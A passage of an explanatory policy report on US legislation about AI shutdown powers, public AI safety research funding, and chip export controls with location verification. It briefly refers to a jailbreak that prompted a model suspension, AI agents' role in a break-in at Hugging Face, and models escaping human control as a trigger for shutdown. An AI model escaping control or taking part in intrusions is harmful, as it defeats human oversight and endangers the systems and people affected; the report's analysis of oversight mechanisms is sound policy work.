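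A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a cautious official could leave a model switched off long after the danger had passed. The bill is in committee, according to *AI Kill Switch Act* by the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

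### Suspension under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers training and use inside the company as well as sales, so it could have applied to OpenAI's research model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that "imminent" means present or impending.

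The secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this if there wasn't time. The order would last at most 45 days. The company could request a hearing within the first 10 days, and the department would have to hold it and issue a decision within 30 days of the request. The secretary would have to show adequate evidence at the hearing. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

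Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A court could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A provisional order could cover all 18 days of Anthropic's suspension, and if the secretary then let the order lapse, no court would ever examine the evidence.

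An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not make a small change and sell the same system under a new name. It would be much less effective against published weights, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It would not bind an unconnected person who had already downloaded the model.

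The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That seems to bar a repeat of what happened in June, but an administration could try to get around it by citing another reason, such as an ordinary export concern about a foreign customer.

The bill sets a high threshold for shutting down an AI model. The commerce secretary could act only if there were an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Food and Drug Administration can stop a device that would probably cause a patient serious harm. A somewhat higher threshold is reasonable for AI, because a model has far more users than most medical devices and shutting it down would disrupt more people. But the bill includes no intermediate power to withdraw a model that repeatedly harms people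 in smaller numbers.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's proposal became public on 16 October, when Politico reported that the company had been showing a draft to members of Congress. It uses a similar threshold, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington to order the suspension. The draft would bar every other federal department or officer from suspending a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators would periodically examine the company and its models, and would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to notify the department of an imminent risk. These reports would give the government some of the evidence it needs in court, but would be less useful for a danger that arose between assessments.

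Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic can fairly say that the draft follows from its June statement, which accepted a blocking power under a fair process. Anthropic has also just lost its best products for nearly three weeks, and its proposed rule would make such a loss much harder to impose.

### Should an official or a judge decide?

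| Scheme | Trigger | Who decides | When the model stops | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | An undisclosed security concern | Commerce Department | Within hours, in practice | Very limited |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | Homeland security secretary | As soon as practicable after the order | Reconsideration by the secretary; federal appeals court |
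| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | On the timetable in the order | Department hearing; federal court after a final order |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | Federal judge | After the judge orders it | A judge hears the case before the model stops |

Executive control is attractive mainly because it is fast. A model that is attacking other computers can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare a case. Officials can also use classified intelligence, consult government scientists and adjust an order as the facts change. Judges can act faster than the General Motors case suggests, since they can grant a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks. But they would usually know nothing about the model beforehand, and a cautious judge might want stronger proof than anyone could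 assemble in an afternoon.

Anthropic's experience is the best argument for having judges review shutdown orders. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, in a separate dispute, and Just Security noted speculation that the government used the June order to single it out. Nobody has shown that this was the motive. Still, an official who can shut down one company's product without judicial review can use that power to punish critics, help a rival, or extract promises that no statute requires. Companies that fear such an official may also share less about their models' faults.

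If Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, the Kill Switch Act would not have allowed an order in the June case, because no covered incident had occurred. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would probably have refused one. The FRONTIER Act would also have required an imminent catastrophic risk, but the commerce secretary alone would have decided whether one existed, and no court could have reviewed that decision in time to matter.

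A sensible compromise would let the secretary stop a model immediately, but the order would expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Federal courts already apply that limit to restraining orders they issue without hearing the other side, and judges can examine classified evidence in private. If this rule had been in force in June, the Commerce Department would have had to justify its order to a judge by the 26th, four days before it lifted the controls.

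## Did Congress fund public AI safety research?

Congress has funded some public AI safety research, but has set aside only tens of millions of dollars specifically for it. Bengio wanted an effort on the scale of the space programme. Proposals to fund research attracted sponsors from both parties more easily than proposals for licences or shutdown powers did, but Congress has not funded most of what those sponsors proposed.

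### What the professors wanted

Russell wanted far more funding than the small safety programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF) provided, but he never named a sum. He wanted the money spent on research into AI systems that are safe by design. These included systems that learn what people want, systems that reason only in ways engineers can prove are sound, and systems built from well-understood parts, so that engineers can work out how the whole behaves.

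The Apollo programme cost about $26 billion at the time, or roughly $260 billion in 2020 dollars. Taken literally, Bengio's comparison meant spending tens of billions a year. He also praised a much cheaper model, the British government's AI taskforce, as a good way to start. Its initial funding was £100 million.

By December, Bengio had expanded his July plan for a network of secure laboratories. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), he proposed that governments fund the laboratories, which would build frontier AI themselves, so that if one system went rogue or fell into the wrong hands, the others could help defend against it. This would cost far more than ordinary university research because a frontier laboratory has to buy roughly as much computing power as its commercial rivals.

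Both men also expected regulation to make companies fund more safety research. Bengio argued in December that companies would invest much more in safety if they had to prove their systems safe before release. Congress hasn't imposed that requirement, so safety research depends more on public money.

### Proposed, authorised, appropriated and spent

Anyone can propose a sum, whether in the president's annual budget request or a senator's press release. Congress authorises a sum by passing a law that sets up a programme and sets the amount it may receive, but that law usually provides no money. The money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that lets an agency draw on the Treasury, normally for one fiscal year. Fiscal year 2026 ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. The agency then commits the money by awarding grants and signing contracts, and researchers spend it over the following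 years.

Congress can appropriate far less than it authorises. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, but Congress appropriated less than half of that, $8.75 billion.

Appropriated money can also go unspent, or researchers can lose a grant after it is awarded. In the spring of 2025, NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants that Congress had already funded.

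### The NSF safety programme

The programme Russell called small was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF announced it on 27 February 2023, five months before he testified, so his testimony did not prompt it. According to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the announcement came after a year of negotiation.

NSF planned to award $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024, according to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It partnered with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures Foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If that was all the private money, donors covered a quarter of the planned total and taxpayers covered the rest, about $7.5 million a year, or less than 0.1% of NSF's budget.

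The call was well designed. Applicants had to state precisely what safety meant for their system, under what conditions it would hold, and how they would check it. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate at ordinary tasks, which matters because a researcher can easily describe work on making AI more capable as safety research. NSF also wanted methods for finding out how trained models work internally, which Russell saw as a basic gap in the field.

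The grants were too small to train anything close to a leading commercial model. The larger kind paid at most $1.5 million over up to four years. Spread evenly over four years, that is $375,000 a year, which could support a few doctoral students and some computing time.

NSF later announced awards totalling $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most concern robots, self-driving cars, power grids or general methods for systems that act in the physical world. Judging by the project summaries, only two focus on generative AI, the kind that had alarmed the senators. A Harvard University project is working on mathematical guarantees that systems such as ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. A project at the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois is developing ways to check and enforce safety limits on AI programs that generate sequences, such as text. The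 other nine may still produce methods useful for generative AI, since chatbots and self-driving cars both need to detect unfamiliar situations.

Proposals for a second round were due in January 2024. The call covered only those two fiscal years, and NSF now lists the programme as archived. There is no sign of a third round. Congress had never created the programme by law, so NSF could let it end without anyone's approval.

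NSF supports related work elsewhere. In May 2023, for instance, it announced a $20 million institute for trustworthy AI, led by the University of Maryland, with money from NIST. But the institute deals mostly with public trust and participation in AI, and much less with loss of control.

### Computing power for academics

Few universities can afford the computers needed to study large models. The CREATE AI Act would help by creating a permanent legal basis for the National AI Research Resource, a shared service that gives researchers computing power, data and AI tools.

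Members introduced the bill in both chambers within days of the July 2023 hearing. Congress had already ordered a study of the resource in 2020, and the resulting task force estimated in January 2023 that it would cost about $2.6 billion over six years. Committees in both chambers approved the bill in 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Obernolte reintroduced it in March 2025. It was still in committee almost a year later, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

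NSF started a pilot with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners in January 2024, without waiting for the bill. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Researchers therefore got some of what the bill would provide, but partly as gifts from companies that could stop giving and whose products the researchers might want to criticise. California has since planned its own public computing cluster.

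Academics could use the resource for safety research, such as looking for deception in a language model, or for other work, such as making a model better at chemistry or writing code. NSF prioritised safe and trustworthy AI in the pilot's early projects, but a later director could drop that preference. The bill would still help safety research, because outsiders who cannot run large models have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. Its sponsors could help more by reserving a share of the computing time for safety work.

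### The $32 billion target

The largest funding proposal came from the Senate. In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties published a roadmap for AI policy. They urged Congress to start spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation as soon as possible. They also supported the research resource and more money for the government's AI testing.

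The roadmap followed nine private forums with outside experts, including one to which Russell and Bengio submitted statements. But the senators took the $32 billion figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that published it in 2021. The commission wanted civilian spending on AI research to double every year until it reached that level in fiscal 2026. Its main concern was American competition with China, and neither it nor the senators said how much of the total should go to safety.

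Congress fell far short of the senators' target. For fiscal 2026 it gave NSF and NIST a combined $10.6 billion or so for all their work, from astronomy to building standards. The same spending act provided $33.2 billion for all the science agencies it covers, including NASA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. To reach the target, Congress would have had to provide almost another $33.2 billion for AI alone, less whatever other departments already spent on it.

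The target was probably never realistic. A framework's authors can propose any sum without having to say which taxes to raise or which programmes to cut.

### A testing centre without a law

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the closest US equivalent of the British body Bengio admired. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it inside NIST. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. MeriTalk reported that officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. CAISI still tests advanced models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and several of the bills on mandatory testing would have expanded its duties.

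No law established CAISI, so a commerce secretary can change its purpose or close it without a vote in Congress. Obernolte called it unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency".

Congress has nevertheless funded CAISI, which received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The statement that accompanied the fiscal 2026 act, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, but "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI. NIST could therefore have given CAISI less than $10 million without going against the instruction.

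Ten million dollars would pay for 25 technical employees for a year, if each costs $400,000 including overheads, and would leave nothing for computing. Britain's initial £100 million was worth about 12 times as much. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the House Science Committee in July 2026 that CAISI needed more resources, partly because the experts it wants can easily earn more in industry.

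Two bills would give CAISI a legal basis. Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republican senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. A committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The new version would also make it easier for the government to hire AI experts, which might help CAISI as much as a larger budget. CAISI would write voluntary standards.

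The House Science Committee unanimously approved the House bill, Obernolte's H.R. 9363, on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would provide $20 million a year, a fifth of what the Great American AI Act draft had proposed three weeks earlier. That draft would have authorised $100 million a year through fiscal 2029, according to FedScoop.

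Obernolte proposed restoring the $100 million at the committee session, then withdrew his amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. A month later, the day after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in, Obernolte told Kratsios that the right figure was probably close to $100 million.

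His caution in June is hard to understand. An authorisation of $100 million would only have permitted Congress to spend that much, and appropriators could have provided less until CAISI showed that it could use more.

### The fight over science budgets

The main budget fight of 2025 was over whether NSF would keep enough money for research of any kind. President Trump proposed cutting its budget by 57% for fiscal 2026. The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $9 billion, close to the existing level. The final act, which Trump signed on 23 January 2026, kept NSF's research account unchanged at $7.18 billion, according to a summary from the committee. Congress did not cut NIST's budget either. The administration had asked for $325 million less, but a House panel voted for an increase, MeriTalk reported, and the final act gave NIST $1.85 billion.

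For fiscal 2027, the administration again proposed cutting NSF, this time by 54%. On 13 May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with a smaller cut of 20%, which would give NSF $7 billion. The bill would also give NIST about $1 billion, $160 million less than in 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). That figure appears to refer to NIST's main research account. Six weeks later the House Science Committee voted to double funding for CAISI, which is part of NIST, but the Appropriations Committee controls that funding.

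Saving NSF's budget probably did more for safety research than any AI bill did, because that budget funds grants and a 57% cut would have left little money for new programmes. But Congress was protecting science in general, and the research total does not require NSF to spend more on AI safety or revive the programme it archived.

### The sums side by side

For comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, most of it on research and training.

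| Item | Sum | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Senate roadmap, civilian AI | At least $32 billion a year | Proposed |
| National AI Research Resource | $2.6 billion over six years | Proposed |
| CAISI, draft bill of June 2026 | $100 million a year | Proposed |
| CAISI, H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Proposed, and approved in committee |
| NSF, all subjects, fiscal 2026 | $17.8 billion | Authorised |
| NSF, all subjects, fiscal 2026 | $8.75 billion | Appropriated |
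| NIST's AI work, fiscal 2026 | At least $55 million | Appropriated |
| CAISI's part of that work | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| NSF safety programme | $20 million over two years, including $5 million from donors | Planned by NSF |
| NSF safety programme, announced awards | $10.9 million | Awarded |
| OpenAI's computing, 2024 | About $7 billion | Spent (estimate) |

CAISI's three years of funding and the public share of the NSF programme add up to about $45 million at most, less than 1% of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. The total leaves out the rest of NIST's AI work, military research and other NSF grants, some of which also make AI safer. Even if the omitted funding were ten times as large as this total, the government would still have spent far less over several years than OpenAI spent on computing in 2024, and far less than the parity Bengio had asked for.

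### Was research money the easiest request to grant?

Research money is often seen as the easiest safety request for a politician to support, and it has drawn broader support than any licensing bill. Grants don't restrict companies, and they bring money to universities in members' home states. Legislators who disagree about whether AI could escape human control can still agree to study the question. The House Science Committee was unanimous on CAISI, which a Trump adviser also backed, and the CREATE AI Act has had Republican and Democratic sponsors from the start.

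But that support is for authorising research, which requires members to give up almost nothing. Appropriators have to divide a fixed total, and the bill that funds NSF and NIST also funds the FBI, federal prisons and NASA, so university laboratories compete badly against needs such as prison staffing.

A shortage of money explains only part of the result. The House bill for fiscal 2027 would provide $77.3 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. Raising CAISI's funding from $10 million to $100 million would take about 0.1% of that. The bill's total is $670 million below the previous year's, yet NSF alone would lose $1.75 billion, so the committee was shifting money from science to other uses. Congress could afford a much larger safety programme but has given it a low priority.

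One reason may be that nobody visibly loses when the money doesn't arrive. If Congress had cut a weather satellite, its builders and users would have complained at once, but few people depend on a safety programme that never grew. The companies best placed to say what the programme could have found do their own research. The break-in at Hugging Face changed this a little by giving Obernolte an example to cite.

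Another reasonable argument is that more money would not have bought much, because the best-known researchers often work for AI companies and academics may not get access to the newest models however large their grants are. These are good reasons to raise government pay and require companies to give researchers access, but weaker reasons to keep budgets low. University researchers can learn a great deal from models that anyone can download, and the government cannot hire people without money to pay them.

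Appropriators could make a modest start without passing any of the AI bills. In the next explanatory statement, they could change CAISI's funding from "up to" a given amount to "no less than" that amount, as they already did for NIST's AI work as a whole. They could also use the statement to tell NSF to reopen its safety programme every year.

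## How did oversight of computing power become export control?

Congress has never required AI developers in the United States to register their chips or training runs, although an executive order made the largest developers report both for about a year. By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks on AI chips sent abroad. Bengio and Russell had wanted governments to know who was training powerful models anywhere, but the bills that won votes are meant to keep American computing power away from China.

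### Why the professors chose computing power

Training compute is easier to regulate than a model's abilities because a developer can calculate it in advance. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the useful operations each one performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, and tests miss some abilities.

A government can police a handful of chipmakers, whereas Russell thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software. Models trained with more computing power are generally more capable, though the link is loose. Bengio named computing power as only one source of an AI system's raw intellectual power, alongside algorithms and data, and suggested monitoring all three and possibly restricting them.

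The registers of hardware and large training runs would only have shown the government who could train a powerful model and who was about to. Russell's software-checking chips would have enforced a rule on every computer that contained one. Today's machines run anything that isn't known to be malicious, but he wanted machines that "run nothing unless it's known to be safe". He suggested that software companies could speed up the change by releasing new versions that work only on the new machines.

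### The reporting duty of 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which provided much of what the professors wanted from the two registers. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the federal government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

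Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about a month of real training.

The order did not require anyone to get permission. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Critics objected that Biden was stretching a law about production to cover routine reporting. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made companies report every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Trump could end the reporting requirement without Congress because Congress had never voted on it.

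### What a threshold of 10^26 covers

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The estimate relies on leaked figures, according to which OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for roughly 95 days. The chips reportedly ran at about a third of their maximum speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold and 25 times the figure for GPT-4.

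Biden's order did not cover the most capable model on sale when the professors testified, because his officials had set the threshold for the next generation of models.

The number remained in use after the order ended. Romney's group had used it in their April 2024 framework, which would also have made companies that sell or rent out large amounts of AI hardware report big purchases and vet their customers. That was the closest any group of senators came to Russell's hardware register. The text of S. 2938 uses the same number but leaves the monitoring of hardware and cloud services to a later plan by the Secretary of Energy.

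Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly as training methods improve. This is a good reason not to treat a model below the threshold as safe, but a weaker reason to give up reporting requirements, since regulators only need the threshold to identify models worth a closer look, and they can revise it.

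Counting operations is also harder than the bills make it seem. S. 2938 covers a system "trained using" more than 10^26 operations but doesn't specify whether that includes computing spent on generating training data with another model. A company could spend 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model, then use its answers to train a smaller one with 2 × 10^25. The smaller model may have many of the larger one's abilities, but the company could argue that the bill doesn't cover the smaller model.

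Outsiders cannot settle such questions for closed models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute, and other leading companies have become similarly secretive. Customers who use a model over the internet see only its answers, so estimators rely on leaks, executives' remarks and the size of a company's data centres. An error of a factor of two would not change the conclusion about Grok 4, but it would for a model estimated at 8 × 10^25. If a model's weights are published, anyone can count its parameters, but only the developer knows how much data it was trained on.

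S. 2938 would let the Secretary demand these details, but it has no procedure for finding a developer that wrongly decides it isn't covered. A hardware register would help, because an official could ask why a company with enough chips to perform 10^26 operations a month reports only small training runs.

### The turn to exports

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which used the same threshold for export control. It would have required licences to export chips to most countries, and to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Trump administration refused to enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. By then, members of both parties were working on narrower export bills.

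The Chip Security Act has the broadest recorded support. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsors the bill, H.R. 3447. His best-known partner on it is Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them to China or another restricted country. Chipmakers would have to report suspected diversion, and the department would study further methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

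The department could choose among inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chip. According to Legis1, the original bill had 17 Republican and 13 Democratic backers and gave the department 180 days to impose the requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version gives it a year.

The committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. *UNANIMOUS*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

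Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, took a different approach in his GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its defence bill, by 77 votes to 20, but it was dropped in negotiations with the House. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had led a lobbying effort against it with White House backing.

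In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, although none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more control over such decisions. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored the House bill, H.R. 6875, and Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, back the Senate version. The original bill would have let Congress review and block chip sales, much as it can with arms sales, and later versions added an outright ban. Mast's committee had advanced the bill with significant bipartisan support by July 2026, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Sen. Banks's office, 2026).

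Reports differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues described a revised version that would permanently forbid selling the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland reported a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell chips. Blackwell chips are one generation newer than the H200, so the ban Eastland described would apparently let the administration decide whether to allow H200 sales.

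### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that could not legally buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them abroad. As controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Mike Lawler, would let the Commerce Department require licences for this kind of remote access, as it does for shipments. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. It had not become law by mid-November, when the department issued its own rule.

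The rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone exporting advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing capacity. The limit is roughly the capacity of 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together and the licence requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

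This is a very low limit by domestic standards. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 of them perform 3 × 10^17. They would need about two years to match GPT-4's training and more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The measures differ, since one counts capacity and the other counts operations spent on a single model. Still, the US government now wants to know when a Chinese company rents a cluster of this size, while no bill in Congress would make an American company report a training run until it was much larger.

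The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had advised companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside export law, and it had supported Lawler's bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. Congress could remove the doubt by passing the AI OVERWATCH Act, which now includes provisions on remote access.

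### Inclusion in the defence bill

The Senate put the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act into its version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leaders involved to approve including all three in the final text, Eastland reported. That text was not yet public on 4 December, and both chambers still had to pass it.

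The prospects looked good, since Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wanted money for defence and the war with Iran. (The act only authorises that spending, but a president who wants it would find a veto awkward.)

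### How a chip could prove where it is

The signal method uses a secret key and a time measurement. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The signature shows which chip replied. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes such cryptographic challenges as a way to use technology that chips already contain.

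The server also times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so the chip can never seem closer than it is. The smuggler can also keep the chip offline, but then officials at least know which chip to ask about.

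Russell's signature check would need many of the same parts as a location check, including secret keys, tamper-resistant hardware, and trusted software that runs before anything else. But under Russell's scheme, the chip would run a program only if its signature was valid, whereas a location check lets an outsider verify where the chip is.

A signature shows only that an authorised producer approved the program. For the later version, which uses proofs, Russell pointed to proof-carrying code, a method the computer scientist George Necula described in the 1990s. The programmer attaches a mathematical proof that the program obeys a stated rule, and the computer checks the proof, which is much easier than finding one. This can work for a rule such as never accessing another program's memory, but nobody knows how to write "will not escape human control" as such a rule.

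Russell's plan also has a problem he didn't discuss. Most of what a chip loads to run a language model is data, the model's weights. The program itself is fairly short and will run a harmless model or a dangerous one depending on which weights it loads, so a useful check would have to cover the weights too. Checking a training run would be even harder, because the weights start out as random numbers and there is not yet a trained model to prove anything about.

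The Chip Security Act avoids this problem because it doesn't involve checking what a chip is running. It also gives the government no way to turn off a smuggled chip. Foster originally wanted to go further, and told Reuters in 2025 that his bill would stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The draft that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* examined instead forbade any feature that could disable a chip without due process, and left for further study methods such as slowing a chip down.

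Nvidia had a serious argument against the stronger version. It warned in 2025 that hackers could use a kill switch built into chips to disable hospitals or power grids. That objection applies even more to Russell's plan, which would put such a lock in every computer, and much less to a location check, which only reports where a chip is.

### Is the tracking workable?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He conceded that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

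Nvidia's own conduct supports Foster. Its Fleet Intelligence software uses network delays and data that chips already produce to estimate where they are, according to the Russian-language article *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026). On 30 November the company announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software to verify their chips' locations. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reported that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, but Nvidia hadn't announced a start date or what would happen to customers who refused. Software for cooperative customers is easier to build than a check that resists smugglers, so the announcement doesn't prove that the bill will work, but it does make it hard to defend calling location verification "infeasible".

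Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology works at a global scale before anyone requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, pointed out that this demand is circular, because nobody can test a system at global scale while the industry opposes deploying it.

Other critics find the bill too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objected that it allows "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise ones, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, also thought a year was too long to wait. The first complaint is fair, but the Commerce Department could require surprise inspections when it writes the rules.

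Nvidia has also argued that the known diversion of chips is tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has. If so, tracking would have little effect on China's AI industry. But the known cases are only a minimum, and tracking is meant partly to find the rest.

### Why a check aimed at China won votes

Tracking chips abroad was easier to vote for because the burden falls on foreign buyers and a few chipmakers, whereas a domestic register would apply to the country's largest AI developers. Export control also already had a statute and an agency, but Congress would have to create the legal basis for a domestic register.

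Supporters of the export bills also didn't need to believe that AI could escape human control. When the Chip Security Act cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee, its backers said it supported Trump's AI Action Plan and would protect America's advantage over China. Even the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organisation published the 2023 statement on extinction, made its case on trade grounds, arguing that American companies could sell more chips abroad if officials could see where the chips went.

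Hostility to China was not enough by itself to pass a bill, though. The GAIN AI Act was also aimed at China, and Nvidia and the White House defeated it. In the year that followed, the White House helped write parts of the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though it had not endorsed the three bills by 11 November. Trump had already said repeatedly that he did not want China to buy Blackwell chips.

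US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, for allegedly smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

No proposal for a domestic register reached a floor vote. Congressional leaders advanced the export bills and left the others in committee, so the lack of a register does not show that Congress considered the idea and rejected it. The export bills do little about the danger that worried the professors most. The Chip Security Act applies to chips sent abroad, so the government would learn nothing from it about training runs inside the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are.

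Foster may reopen the question with a stricter bill. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reported that he plans to introduce it in 2027, and that it would require operators of advanced processors to hold a licence and each chip to verify that licence before connecting. He has not published the text. If the bill covered data centres in the United States, the licence records would amount to the hardware register that Russell wanted. The chips would check only who was using them, so a licensed company could still train whatever it liked.

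## Did Congress take up international coordination?

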